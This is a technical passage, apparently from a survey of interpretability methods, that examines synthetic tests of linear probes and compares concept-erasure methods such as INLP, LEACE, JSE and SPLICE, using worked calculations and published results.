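Grant and colleagues varied both *k* and the learning rate in the harder version of their test, where the swap matrix has to work on classes it was not trained on. They trained the matrix to make the classifier give the intended answer, to keep the edited vectors close to natural ones with the intended features, or to do both. For each combination, they plotted interchange intervention accuracy and divergence on the training and held-out classes. They report the results only as plots and draw no conclusion in the text about the effect of *k*.

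Swaps could get harder as *k* grows because training has more ways to fit the example swaps by coincidence. The matrix has 342 trainable numbers when *k* = 16 and 66,822 when *k* = 256.

Divergence is also hard to compare across values of *k*, because noise adds more to the distance between vectors as *k* grows. With this recipe, two natural vectors of the same class typically differ by 0.2 in the two feature entries combined, but by 5.7 in the noise entries when *k* = 16 and by 22.6 when *k* = 256. A distance over the whole vector would therefore hardly change if an edit got a feature slightly wrong.

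Grant and colleagues therefore also measure divergence along the feature dimensions alone. They use the Earth Mover's Distance, the average distance the points of one set must move to turn it into the other, and scale it by the number of extra noise dimensions, *k*. If this means dividing by *k*, the same error in a feature contributes one-sixteenth as much at *k* = 256 as at *k* = 16, so a lower value at large *k* need not mean better edits.

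### Equal variances or a power law

Grant and colleagues' noise dimensions all have the same variance, but representations in language models vary far more along a few directions than along the rest. Li and colleagues sorted the variances along the principal axes of representations in two families of open models, OLMo and Pythia, and found that they follow a power law in which the variance on the *i*-th axis is roughly proportional to *i*^(−α). A larger α means a steeper decline, and α = 0 means every axis has the same variance, as in Grant and colleagues' noise.

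*Spectral Scaling Laws in Language Models* (2025) reports α values of about 1.1 to 1.3 for the feed-forward layers of models such as LLaMA. With α = 1.2 and 768 dimensions, the first axis accounts for 23% of the variance and the first tenth of the axes accounts for 82%. If every axis had equal variance, those shares would be 0.13% and 10%.

The paper also estimates how many dimensions the activations effectively use. One measure, the participation ratio, is the squared sum of the variances divided by the sum of their squares. It equals the number of dimensions when all variances are equal, and 1 when a single axis has all the variance. The paper reports a ratio of 14 for a model with 130 million parameters and 768 feed-forward units. A power law with α = 1.2 would give 13, while equal-variance noise would give 768. A second measure, based on entropy, gives more weight to the small variances.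 It is 135 for the same model but only 62 for the power law, so the real activations have more variance in the tail than this power law does, though it is still a much closer match than equal variances.

Theory also suggests that power laws should appear inside networks. Paquette, Xiao and Zhu (2026), in *Power-Law Spectrum of the Random Feature Model*, proved that if a layer's inputs have power-law variances, a layer with random weights passes the exponent on to its outputs, apart from logarithmic factors. Their proof covers Gaussian inputs and polynomial activation functions. Training then changes the variances. Li and colleagues found that representations first collapse onto a few directions, then spread out, and later become concentrated again. *Logic Before Language* (2026) reports the same spreading and later concentration in models with 254 million parameters. A benchmark should therefore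 vary α.

These measurements cover all the variation in the activations, including variation from every concept that the model represents. They are a reasonable guide for a benchmark with one or two labelled concepts, since everything else then counts as noise. But the variances don't show where a concept's direction lies or whether the noise is Gaussian. *Decodability Is Not Validity* (Klein, 2026) uses Gaussian noise with power-law variances in a 256-dimensional test of probes, but cautions that the test is not a model of real representations.

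Some of the results above hardly depend on which kind of noise is used. When both kinds have the same total variance, as a fair comparison requires, the cosine stays roughly the same, because the error of the class averages depends mainly on that total. Cover's count does not change, because stretching or shrinking an axis never makes a separable labelling inseparable. In practice, though, probes may fit fewer random labels when some axes have little variance, because a plane that relies on those axes needs large weights, and most probes are trained with a penalty on large weights.

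A concept's position matters much more when the noise variances follow a power law than when they are equal. With 256 noise dimensions, an average variance of 1 and α = 1.2, the standard deviation is 8.1 on the noisiest axis and 0.29 on the quietest. Suppose two classes differ by 1 along one of these axes. A classifier that reads only that axis is right 52% of the time on the noisiest axis and 96% on the quietest. With equal variances, its accuracy is 69% on every axis. Anyone building a benchmark with power-law noise should therefore state where they place the concepts, or place them at random many times and report the spread of results.

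PCA would also give different results if the 16 noise dimensions of the grid data had power-law variances with α = 1.2 and the same total variance. Two of them would vary more than g₂ and four more than g₁, so g₂ would drop from first place to third and g₁ would come sixth. Because g₁ would no longer be tied with 16 noise dimensions, a few thousand vectors would be enough for PCA to find a component that matches it almost exactly. Without labels, though, the researcher couldn't tell that this component matters more than the noise components ranked above it.

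## Testing whether a probe finds the right direction

Unlike PCA, a probe uses labels, and with enough examples the random error in its direction shrinks towards zero. But its direction can still differ from the concept's, because the probe is trained to predict the labels accurately, and the direction that does this best is often not the concept's.

### A more accurate probe that is 39 degrees off

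Take two equally common classes whose averages differ by 1 in the first entry and are the same in the second. The noise in each entry has variance 1, with a correlation of 0.8 between the entries. This is the earlier example of two tilted ellipses, with the ellipses half as far apart. The difference between the class averages, (1, 0), is the concept direction by construction. A classifier that uses this direction has its threshold half a standard deviation from each average and is right 69% of the time.

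The best linear classifier has weights proportional to the inverse of the noise covariance matrix times the difference of averages, which gives (1, −0.8). Subtracting 0.8 times the second entry from the first leaves the gap between the classes at 1 but lowers the noise variance from 1 to 1 + 0.64 − 1.28 = 0.36. Each average is then 0.83 standard deviations from the threshold, so accuracy rises to 80%. The second entry gets almost as much weight as the first, although it has the same distribution in both classes.

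The direction (1, −0.8) is better for prediction but worse for editing. A correct edit from the lower class to the upper adds (1, 0). If a researcher instead moves the vector along the probe's direction until the probe's score has risen by the same amount, the edit adds (0.61, −0.49). This makes only 61% of the intended change to the first entry and also changes the second entry, which should have stayed the same. The researcher can't detect the error from the probe's score, because both edits raise it by 1. They can't detect it from the network's output either if later layers happen to use the same weights as the probe.

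### Filters and patterns

Neuroscientists ran into this problem when they trained classifiers on brain recordings and read the weights as a map of where a mental process takes place. In *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013) call the weights that extract a signal a *filter* and the way the signal shows up in the measurements a *pattern*. A good filter is enough to run a brain-computer interface, but a surgeon needs the pattern to decide where it is safe to cut.

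The simplest example has two measurement channels. One records the signal plus a heartbeat, and the other records only the heartbeat. Subtracting the second channel from the first recovers the signal perfectly, so the filter is (1, −1), while the pattern is (1, 0). In another example the filter is (1, 2), so the channel without the signal gets twice the weight of the channel with it.

Haufe and colleagues also show how to turn a filter into a pattern. For a single probe with weights *w*, the pattern is

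```
a = S w / (w · S w)
```

where *S* is the covariance matrix of all the data, with both classes together. In our example, the gap between the classes adds 0.25 to the variance of the first entry:

```
S = | 1.25  0.8 |        w = (1, −0.8)
    | 0.8   1   |

S w = (0.61, 0)          w · S w = 0.61          a = (1, 0)
```

The conversion recovers the concept direction from a probe that was 39 degrees off. For a probe fitted by least squares to two classes, the result always points along the difference between the class averages, which the researcher could have computed directly. The conversion is more useful for other kinds of probe, or when only the probe's weights and unlabelled data are available.

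To measure how much the distinction matters, Haufe and colleagues simulated 100 data sets, each with 1,000 measurements from 64 channels on an eight-by-eight grid. The signal made up 10% of the data, a distracting signal 60% and random noise 30%. The signal appeared in the upper-left and lower-left corners of the grid, and the distractor in the upper-left and upper-right corners. The correlation between a logistic classifier's weights and the signal's true pattern was 0.44. Penalties on large weights, which researchers often use to make weights easier to interpret, raised the correlation to 0.65 or 0.76, depending on the penalty. Converting the weights to patterns raised it to between 0.96 and 0.99 for all the classifiers.

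All the filters had large weights in the upper-right corner, where there was no signal. These weights were stable across the 100 data sets, so they would have passed a significance test. The classifier can't cancel the distractor without them, so more data would not remove them.

Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022) applied the distinction to image classifiers in *Navigating Neural Space*. They made image sets in which they could add or remove a concept, for instance by stamping a time onto photographs of skin lesions. The resulting change in a network's representation of an image serves as the true direction for that image. The difference of class averages had a higher cosine with the true direction than the weights of a linear classifier did, in all 13 convolutional layers of one network and on all three image sets. However, the classifier's weights were better at separating images with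 the concept from images without it.

This test defines the true direction as a pattern, so the result shows that averages estimate patterns well, but it is not evidence against using filters as detectors. Pahde and colleagues recommend classifier weights for deciding whether a concept is present.

They also tested each estimate of the timestamp direction by retraining networks with a penalty for relying on it. Before retraining, an attribution method, which divides a network's decision among the parts of the image, assigned 62% of one network's decision to the timestamp. Retraining with the difference of averages cut this share to 26%, while retraining with four kinds of classifier weights left it between 54% and 60%. In another network, ResNet18, retraining with the difference of averages raised accuracy on images that all carried the timestamp from 54% to 73%, but lowered accuracy on clean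 images from 84% to 76%.

Rescaling the data affects filters and patterns differently. If we multiply the first entry of our example by 10, the concept and the difference of averages still lie along the first axis. The best classifier's weights become (0.1, −0.8), which is 83 degrees from that axis instead of 39, though its predictions don't change. Researchers who report angles therefore need to state the units they used. Many probes are trained on entries rescaled to variance 1. To return to the original units, a researcher divides a filter's entries by the original standard deviations and multiplies a pattern's entries by them.

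### Klein's test with a correlated nuisance

In these examples the distractor was independent of the label. Haufe and colleagues caution that patterns cannot separate processes that are correlated with each other, and the difference of class averages has the same weakness. Klein's 256-dimensional test, mentioned earlier for its power-law noise, measures how far this kind of correlation distorts a probe. Its vectors have the form

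*h* = *Tu* + *Nv* + noise,

where the target concept *T* and the nuisance *N* are each 0 or 1, and *u* and *v* are directions of length 1. Klein varies two quantities. The training agreement ρ is the share of training examples in which *T* and *N* are equal, so 0.5 means that they are unrelated. The overlap *c* is the cosine between *u* and *v*.

Klein measures decodability by AUROC, the probability that a random example with the concept scores higher than a random example without it. An AUROC of 1 is a perfect ranking and 0.5 is guessing. It takes two lines to prove that a perfect ranking does not show what a score measures. Compare the score *T* with the score *T* + α*N*, where α is between 0 and 1:

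- Under the second score, every example with the concept gets at least 1, and every example without it gets at most α, which is less than 1.
- So both scores rank every positive example above every negative one, and both have an AUROC of 1.

Klein's CF_N measures how much a probe's score changes when the nuisance *N* changes and the concept *T* does not. The experimenter flips *N* in each example by adding or subtracting *v*, changing nothing else, and records the score before and after. The change is the score with *N* at the value that goes with *T* = 1 in training, minus the score with *N* at its other value. CF_N is the average change divided by the average gap in score between *T* = 1 and *T* = 0, measured on data where *T* and *N* are unrelated. A CF_N of 0 means the nuisance has no net effect, and 1 means that flipping it moves the score as far as changing the concept would. CF_N is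 0 for the score *T* and α for the score *T* + α*N*.

For a probe that uses the difference of class averages, CF_N can be worked out by hand, if we ignore sampling error and Klein's step of rescaling each entry to variance 1. Among examples with *T* = 1, a share ρ has *N* = 1. Among examples with *T* = 0, the share is 1 − ρ. The difference of averages is therefore

```
w = u + (2ρ − 1) v
```

Flipping the nuisance changes the score by *w · v*, and changing the concept changes it by *w · u*. Because *u* and *v* have length 1 and their dot product is *c*,

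```
CF_N = (w · v) / (w · u) = (2ρ − 1 + c) / (1 + (2ρ − 1) c)
```

With no overlap this is 2ρ − 1, which rises from 0 at ρ = 0.5 to 0.8 at ρ = 0.9. With unrelated labels it is *c*.

Klein's results are close to both predictions. With no overlap, CF_N rose from about 0 to about 0.75 as the training agreement rose from 0.5 to 0.9. This held for all three standard probes, which are trained without nuisance labels: difference of averages, logistic regression and partial least squares (which combines several directions related to the label). When the training labels were unrelated, increasing the overlap raised CF_N by 0.83 to 0.87 but changed AUROC by at most 0.03.

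A calculation also predicts the small change in AUROC. If the noise along *u* has a standard deviation of 1, equal to the gap between the classes, the difference-of-averages probe has an AUROC of 0.760 with no overlap and 0.744 with an overlap of 0.8. The change is small because the nuisance adds only a little variation to a score that is already noisy. CF_N goes from 0 to 0.8 over the same range, but a researcher who compared these probes by AUROC would hardly notice a difference.

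### Why classifiers did no better than averages

It may seem odd that logistic regression did no better than the difference of averages, since a classifier can give the nuisance a smaller or even a negative weight. Whether it gains from doing so depends on the noise. If the noise has the same variance σ² in every direction, a least-squares probe trained on a very large sample has

```
CF_N = k σ² / (σ² + (1 − k²) / 4)
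```

where *k* is 2ρ − 1 when only the labels are correlated, and *c* when only the directions overlap. The table gives the calculated values for *k* = 0.8, which covers both 90% agreement and an overlap of 0.8.

| Noise variance σ² | CF_N, difference of averages | CF_N, least-squares probe |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.73 |
| 0.1 | 0.80 | 0.42 |
| 0.01 | 0.80 | 0.08 |

A classifier uses a correlated nuisance as extra evidence when the concept is hard to read, but drops it when the concept is easy to read, because the nuisance then adds almost nothing. The average keeps the nuisance at any noise level. Klein describes the synthetic data as having a low signal-to-noise ratio, which corresponds to the upper rows, and finds that logistic probes ignore overlap much better on one set of real reviews where the target is easier to decode. A benchmark with a single noise level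 could therefore make classifiers look as bad as averages, or far better.

Klein also tested a probe that uses nuisance labels to remove the nuisance direction before training. Its AUROC changed by up to 0.09 as the overlap grew. This is a natural drawback of the method, since removing *v* also removes the part of *u* that lies along *v*. At an overlap of 0.8, the remaining part of *u* has a length of 0.6.

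### Two correct answers

With unrelated labels, the difference of class averages equals *u*, the direction along which the generator wrote the concept and exactly the one to add in an edit. Its CF_N is nevertheless *c*, which can be close to 1, so CF_N can give a poor score to a direction that matches *u* perfectly.

This is the difference, discussed earlier, between encoding a concept and reading it out. In the example with *u* = (1, 0) and *v* = (0.6, 0.8), *u* has a CF_N of 0.6 as a readout, because switching the nuisance on adds 0.6 to the first entry. The probe's direction, (1, −0.75), has a CF_N of 0 because it is at right angles to *v*. The same direction works for both editing and reading only when *u* and *v* are at right angles.

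Correlated labels make a direction worse for both measurement and editing. At 90% label agreement and no overlap, the difference of averages has a CF_N of 0.8 and is 39 degrees from *u*, so its measurements are contaminated and it is a poor direction for editing.

Klein defines two further measures for cases where a researcher has nuisance labels but cannot edit the inputs. The first is the AUROC for the concept on only those examples where *T* and *N* differ. The second holds *T* fixed and measures how well the probe's score ranks examples by *N*. The score *T* + α*N* reveals a flaw in each. It ranks the concept perfectly on examples where *T* and *N* differ, so the first measure shows no problem. With *T* fixed, it ranks the nuisance perfectly for any positive α, so the second measure gives its worst value even when α is 0.01. Klein adds that a score of −*N*, which does not include the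 concept, would also get a perfect result on the first measure.

The cosine needs a baseline too. In 256 dimensions, the cosine between two random directions typically has an absolute value of about 0.06, so a cosine of 0.5 is far from chance even though the angle is 60 degrees. Klein mentions two more papers from 2026 that are relevant to recovered directions. Mueller and colleagues test whether probes and sparse autoencoders disentangle known concepts, and Naowarat and colleagues compare ways of estimating the subspace that holds a concept.

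### Substitutes for a known direction

In real networks, researchers have to look for indirect signs that a probe has learned the wrong thing. Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025), in *Probing the Probes*, trained probes for 148 kinds of object on ResNet50, a network that classifies photographs. Each probe learned from 50 images with the object and 50 without. Every probe separated its training images perfectly, as expected from Cover's count with so few images and so many dimensions. Average accuracy on new images was 81%.

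Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues then trained a second probe for each object, using only images that didn't contain the object. For horses, they collected 50 images without horses that the original probe had classified as horses, and trained the new probe to tell these from other images without horses. The new probes recognized the real objects with 74% accuracy on average, and their directions had an average cosine similarity of 0.62 with those of the original probes. They conclude that much of the original probes' accuracy comes from spurious correlations, such as grass around horses.

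A synthetic check suggests that this comparison is not enough by itself to support the conclusion. Suppose the data contain one concept along *u*, equal noise in all directions and no nuisance. The original probe finds *u*, so its false positives are examples without the concept that noise pushed far along *u*. Given enough data, a second probe trained on them also finds *u*. When the noise has a standard deviation equal to the gap between the classes, both probes are about 69% accurate. The second probe therefore matches the first in both accuracy and direction, even though there is no spurious correlation to learn.

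They also tested this more directly by replacing the backgrounds of the test images with random scenes. Standard classifier probes fell from 83% accuracy to 55%, where guessing would give 50%. Probes trained to match the outline of the object started lower, at 63%, but fell only to 59%. The difference of class averages scored 54% on the new backgrounds, slightly worse than the classifiers, and did not improve with more training images. Pahde and colleagues had found that this difference estimates a concept's direction better than classifiers do. The calculations above reconcile the two results, because averaging is robust to noise that is independent of the concept but keeps anything correlated with the concept.

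Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues also score the share of a probe's positive evidence that comes from inside the object's outline. This share was 16% for the classifiers and 23% for the probes trained on outlines. Another score measures robustness to changes that leave the concept intact, such as flipping the image. It is 1 minus the average absolute cosine between the probe's direction and the resulting change in the representation. Most methods scored above 0.95, but in 2,000 dimensions a random direction would score about 0.98, because it is nearly at right angles to any given change. A high score is therefore informative only for a probe that also detects the concept.

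### Control tasks

An older worry about probes was that they might learn the task themselves, relying little on the representation. Held-out data do not always rule this out, because in text the same words occur in the training and test sets. A probe for parts of speech could memorize that "dog" is a noun and still do well on new sentences.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how easily a probe can memorize labels for individual words. They randomly assigned each distinct word one of the 45 part-of-speech tags, sampling tags in proportion to their frequency. A word keeps its tag in every sentence, whatever its role. A probe can learn this control task only by recognizing individual words and memorizing their tags. Hewitt and Liang define *selectivity* as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

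They probed ELMo, a language model from 2018, with a linear probe and with small neural networks. The table shows the results for its first layer.

| Probe | Parts of speech | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The larger network was 0.1 percentage points more accurate on the real task and 21.6 points more accurate on the control. Shrinking its hidden layer to 10 units restored much of the selectivity with almost no loss of accuracy on the real task. Dropout, then the most popular way to regularize such probes, did not reliably improve selectivity.

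Selectivity and accuracy can also rank layers differently. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but their selectivity was higher on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer's small advantage in accuracy may come from easier access to the identity of each word.

Other researchers disputed the control task's design. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the task is unlike language because it always gives a word such as "love" the same tag, whereas in English the word can be a noun or a verb. The best model for the control task would then be one that only memorizes each word's tag, which would be a poor model of grammar. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports a method that queries the language model with a prompt and scores 74.48% on a control task,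 only 19.80 points below its score on real parts of speech. Judged by this gap, its selectivity, the method would be the worst of those compared, which contradicts the paper's other tests. The paper questions whether success on random labels must come entirely from the probe.

Control tasks have a more basic limit for finding directions, because they test how much a probe can memorize. A linear probe can do badly on random labels and still have its direction tilted by correlated noise or a nuisance. The 80% classifier at the start of this section has only two weights and a constant, far too few to memorize a large data set, yet its direction is 39 degrees off.

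Researchers have since adapted the idea to particular nuisance variables. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict whether copying a given hidden state into a language model will succeed. Copying succeeds more often with states from early in a chain of reasoning, so a probe could do well by detecting position alone. One control therefore shuffles the real labels among states at the same position, which preserves each position's success rate but removes any other relationship between states and labels. All 50 probes at the main layers beat this control, on average by 0.284 in AUROC for one model and 0.263 for another. Position therefore can't fully explain the probes' performance, though another nuisance variable could still account for the difference.

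### Properties that a network does not need

Even a probe with the right direction may detect a concept that the network does not use, as in the tense experiments by Ravichander and colleagues described earlier. They found the same for the grammatical number of subjects and objects. Across four encoders and all three properties, probe accuracy on encoders trained with the property held constant was within 2.6 percentage points of accuracy on encoders trained on the same amount of ordinary data.

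A letter-string task avoids the influence of pretrained word vectors. An encoder learns to judge whether two strings begin with the same letter, training on 20,000 pairs with a *c* inserted somewhere after the first letter according to one of four rules. A probe then tries to detect the *c*, on data where guessing gives 50.2% accuracy.

| Where the *c* occurs in training | Probe accuracy |
|---|---|
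| In a random half of the strings | 90.3% |
| In first strings that begin with *a* | 93.6% |
| In both strings, whenever they begin with *a* | 91.1% |
| In both strings, whenever the correct answer is "same" | 100% |

The encoder solved its task perfectly in all four cases. The *c* reveals the answer only under the last rule, but the probe detected the *c* nine times out of ten even when it was pure noise. Ravichander and colleagues varied the size of the representation from 10 to 600 units, and probes were less accurate on the smaller encoders, which have less room for irrelevant information. Making the probe larger did not consistently raise its accuracy.

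They also tried to remove information about the *c* from the representation. During training, a second classifier tried to detect the *c*, and the encoder was trained to make it fail. In the random case this seemed to work, since the classifier never did better than guessing at any of six strengths of this adversarial training. But a new classifier, trained afterwards on the representations, detected the *c* with 94.5% to 100% accuracy, which was higher than without the adversarial training.

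## Testing concept erasure when concepts are correlated

Concept erasure is harder when two concepts are correlated, because some of the information that predicts the unwanted concept is about the other one. An edit can easily remove both concepts.

### A test with two correlated features

*Removing Spurious Concepts from Neural Network Representations via Joint Subspace Estimation*, which introduced the method known as JSE in 2024, uses vectors with 20 entries. The first entry, *s*, is the unwanted feature. The second, *m*, is the feature needed for the main task. The other 18 are noise. Every entry follows a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1, and only *s* and *m* are correlated, with correlation *r*. Each feature has its own label, drawn at random from a logistic model with slope 3:

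```
P(unwanted label = 1) = 1 / (1 + e^(−3s))
P(main label = 1)     = 1 / (1 + e^(−3m))
```

The labels are noisy, so even a classifier that recovers *m* exactly has a calculated accuracy of only 83.6% on the main label. A correct edit sets *s* to zero and leaves *m* unchanged.

The erasure method learns its edit from correlated data. The test data have no correlation between *s* and *m*, because otherwise a regression could partly rebuild *s* from *m*. A least-squares regression on the test data measures how well each original feature can be predicted from the edited vectors. An error of 0 means the feature is intact and an error of 1 means nothing of it remains, so a correct edit scores 0 for *m* and 1 for *s*. In a second measurement, a new classifier learns the main label from the edited training vectors and then predicts it on the uncorrelated test data. The JSE paper averages over 100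 runs for each value of *r*. A typical data set has 2,000 examples, including 400 for validation.

### Iterative nullspace projection

The oldest of the methods compared here, iterative nullspace projection (INLP), dates from 2020 and repeats three steps:

1. Train a linear probe to predict the unwanted label.
2. Subtract from every vector its component along the probe's weights.
3. Stop if a new probe does no better than always guessing the more common label. Otherwise return to step 1.

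On these data, the first round produces the correct edit. The unwanted label depends only on *s*, so with enough examples a logistic probe learns the weights (3, 0, 0, …), and the projection sets *s* to zero.

After the first projection, *m* alone still predicts the unwanted label with about 74% accuracy at *r* = 0.8, because *m* tends to be high when *s* was high. INLP's second probe therefore finds *m*, and the second projection removes it. Only noise is left, so both rebuilding errors are 1.

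The JSE paper found that INLP's accuracy on the main label falls as the sample grows. The paper's explanation is that a larger sample makes it easier to detect that *m* predicts the unwanted label. In a small sample with a weak correlation, the stopping test may fail to detect this and end the procedure at the right point.

### Least-squares concept erasure

*LEACE* (Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues, 2023) replaced the repeated probes with a formula. Its method, least-squares concept erasure, relies on a theorem that linear predictors can do no better than a constant guess exactly when every class has the same average vector.

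The theorem concerns convex losses, such as squared error and −log *p*, for which averaging several predictions never raises the average loss. Replacing every vector with its class average therefore never raises a linear predictor's loss on the data. If all the class averages are equal, this replacement makes every prediction the same, so the original predictor can do no better than a constant. Conversely, Belrose and colleagues show that whenever the averages differ, a linear predictor can do better than a constant on the usual classification loss.

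Equal class averages are the same thing as zero covariance between the label and every entry. Many linear edits achieve this, and LEACE is the one that moves the vectors least, measured by mean squared distance:

```
x' = x − W⁺ P W (x − μ)
```

Here μ is the average vector. The matrix *W* rescales the data so they vary equally in all directions, *P* keeps only the part correlated with the label, and *W*⁺ undoes the rescaling. The formula subtracts the result from the original vector.

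For a concept with two classes, this simplifies to

```
x' = x − a (w · (x − μ))
```

where *w* holds the weights of a least-squares probe and *a* is the pattern that Haufe and colleagues' formula derives from those weights. LEACE measures the concept with the filter and subtracts it along the pattern. INLP uses the probe's weights for both.

In the test with two features, *w* points along (1, 0) and *a* along (1, *r*), so the edit is

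```
(s, m)  →  (0, m − r s)
```

At *r* = 0.8, the edit changes the vector (1, 1) to (0, 0.2) and (−1, 1) to (0, 1.8). Both vectors had a main feature value of 1 before the edit, but afterward their values differ by 1.6.

The one informative coordinate left is *m* − *rs*. On uncorrelated test data its variance is 1 + *r*², and a regression on it has these errors:

```
error for m = r² / (1 + r²)        error for s = 1 / (1 + r²)
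```

At *r* = 0.8 the errors are 0.39 for *m* and 0.61 for *s*. LEACE therefore damaged the feature it should have kept and only partly removed the target feature.

LEACE still has a large practical advantage over INLP. Belrose and colleagues used both methods to remove part-of-speech information from BERT. After 20 rounds, INLP had removed 360 dimensions, but a classifier could still predict parts of speech better than by always guessing the most common one. LEACE removed 17 dimensions.

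### Joint subspace estimation

JSE also uses the labels of the main task. It trains two logistic probes at the same time, one for each label, under the constraint that their weights are at right angles. It then applies two tests to the direction it found for the unwanted concept:

- The direction must predict the unwanted label better than a constant guess does.
- It must predict the unwanted label better than it predicts the main label.

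An outer loop removes unwanted directions until a candidate fails a test. An inner loop uses the same tests, with the labels exchanged, to find main-task directions and set them aside. Both tests weight the four label combinations equally. Without equal weighting, the many examples in which the labels agree would make any direction look good at predicting both.

The second test keeps JSE from removing *m*. At *r* = 0.8, *m* predicts the unwanted label with about 74% accuracy but the main label with 84%, so JSE assigns *m* to the main task and removes only *s*.

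This depends on the two labels being about equally easy to predict. The JSE paper also tried a slope of 6 for the unwanted label and 2 for the main one, and accuracy dropped at *r* = 0.9. By calculation, *m* then predicts the unwanted label with 83% accuracy and the main label with only 78%, if all examples count equally. The paper avoids the drop by adjusting the second test for the difference in difficulty.

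JSE also assumes that the directions of the two concepts are at right angles, which is true by design in the main test. In a variant where the angle was 75 degrees, JSE removed a little of the main direction and left a little of the unwanted one. It still did better than the other methods, which removed part of the main direction even at *r* = 0.

### The published results

The JSE paper shows the rebuilding errors only in a plot, so the figures of 0.39 and 0.61 above are calculations. A table in its appendix lists the accuracy of the retrained classifiers on uncorrelated test data. It includes RLACE, a method that trains a single projection to prevent a linear classifier from predicting the concept.

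| Method | *r* = 0 | *r* = 0.2 | *r* = 0.5 | *r* = 0.8 | *r* = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 83.7% | 83.6% | 83.4% | 81.9% | 79.4% |
| JSE | 83.7% | 83.6% | 83.4% | 83.3% | 82.9% |
| LEACE | 83.8% | 82.7% | 78.4% | 73.8% | 72.4% |
| RLACE | 83.6% | 83.0% | 79.5% | 74.5% | 72.5% |
| INLP | 83.7% | 79.8% | 61.6% | 55.9% | 55.7% |

The calculation predicts that a classifier using the sign of *m* − 0.8*s* is right 73.6% of the time on uncorrelated data, close to the 73.8% reported in the LEACE row. INLP should fall to 50% in very large samples. It probably scores 55.9% because its probes slightly miss the exact directions and leave traces of *m* in the other entries.

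Unedited vectors give higher accuracy than vectors edited with LEACE, RLACE or INLP at every correlation from 0.2 upwards. The main label depends only on *m*, so an ordinary classifier with enough data does not need *s*. JSE and no editing therefore differ in accuracy by only 1.4 percentage points at *r* = 0.8, and telling them apart requires the rebuilding test.

The accuracies for separate groups show how LEACE fails. At *r* = 0.8, the retrained classifier is right about 56% of the time when the two labels agree and about 92% of the time when they differ. A classifier that relied on *s* in the ordinary way would do better when the labels agree, but this one does worse because LEACE subtracted 0.8*s* from the main feature.

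RLACE shows nearly the same pattern, with about 58% and 91%. This is hard to reconcile with the paper's statement that RLACE removed the unwanted feature about as thoroughly as JSE did. If RLACE had completely removed *s*, accuracy on uncorrelated data could not depend on the unwanted label. A single orthogonal projection that blocks all linear prediction must also leave *m* − *rs*, as LEACE does.

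### Two goals that conflict

Any linear edit that blocks all linear prediction of the unwanted label has the same trouble on this test as LEACE. A linear edit multiplies each vector by a matrix *P* and adds a constant. Belrose and colleagues prove that it blocks all linear prediction of the label exactly when *P* maps the covariance between the vectors and the label to zero. Here this covariance points along *c* = (1, *r*, 0, …, 0), where the second entry is *r* because *m* is correlated with the label through *s*.

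Anything that a later linear classifier computes from the edited vectors is a weighted sum of the original entries, with some weights *v*. Because *P* maps *c* to zero, these weights must satisfy

```
v · c = v₁ + r v₂ = 0
```

so the first two weights are a multiple of (−*r*, 1). Apart from noise, the classifier can read only *m* − *rs*. Reading *m* itself would take the weights (0, 1), for which *v · c* = *r*. That is allowed only when *r* = 0.

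An edit therefore cannot both block every linear prediction of the unwanted label and remove only the unwanted feature. JSE removes only the unwanted feature, so a new probe can still predict the unwanted label from *m* with 74% accuracy. Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025), in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, make the same point about JSE and similar methods.

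Which edit is correct depends on its purpose. An edit meant to hide a person's gender from a linear classifier has to block prediction, even if this removes some information about the person's profession. But if a researcher wants to know how a network would behave without one of its features, the edit should remove only that feature. The JSE test treats this second kind of edit as correct, so LEACE was bound to do badly. A benchmark that scored erasure by a new probe's accuracy on correlated data would reverse the ranking and count a perfect edit of the second kind as a failure.

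LEACE's guarantee also holds only for data with the same correlation as the data used to fit it. If a researcher applies the edit fitted at *r* = 0.8 to uncorrelated data and trains a new linear probe on the result, the probe recovers the unwanted label with about 68% accuracy, using the −0.8*s* term that the edit added to the second entry.

Fitting the edit on uncorrelated data would resolve the conflict, because *c* would then be (1, 0). This is easy in a synthetic benchmark. With real data, researchers can usually balance only the labels, for instance by giving the four label combinations equal weight. The labels are noisy versions of the features, so balancing them removes only part of the features' correlation. The calculated value of *c* changes from (1, 0.8) to about (1, 0.58).

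### SPLICE and retrained classifiers

Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters propose an extension of LEACE called SPLICE. It imposes two conditions on the edit:

```
P c = 0        P d = d
```

Here *c* is again the covariance of the vectors with the unwanted label, and *d* is their covariance with the main label. The first condition prevents linear prediction of the unwanted concept, and the second preserves *d* exactly. Among the edits that satisfy both, SPLICE uses the one that moves the vectors least.

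The argument above applies to SPLICE too, since it satisfies the first condition. In the two-feature test *d* points along (*r*, 1), and solving the two equations gives

```
(s, m)  →  (r, 1) × (m − r s) / (1 − r²)
```

This is the same coordinate as before, written along a different direction and stretched. The table compares four edits at *r* = 0.8, where *t* = *m* − 0.8*s*. Mean projection subtracts each vector's component along the difference between the class averages.

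| Edit | Edited first two entries | Mean squared change | Blocks linear prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove only *s* | (0, *m*) | 1.00 | No |
| LEACE | (0, *t*) | 1.64 | Yes |
| Mean projection | (−0.49*t*, 0.61*t*) | 1.78 | Yes |
| SPLICE | (2.22*t*, 2.78*t*) | 4.56 | Yes |

The last three edits have the same rebuilding errors, 0.39 and 0.61. SPLICE preserves the covariance with the main label but doesn't recover any part of *m* that LEACE lost. It also moves the vectors much further, by more than the two original features' combined variance of 2.

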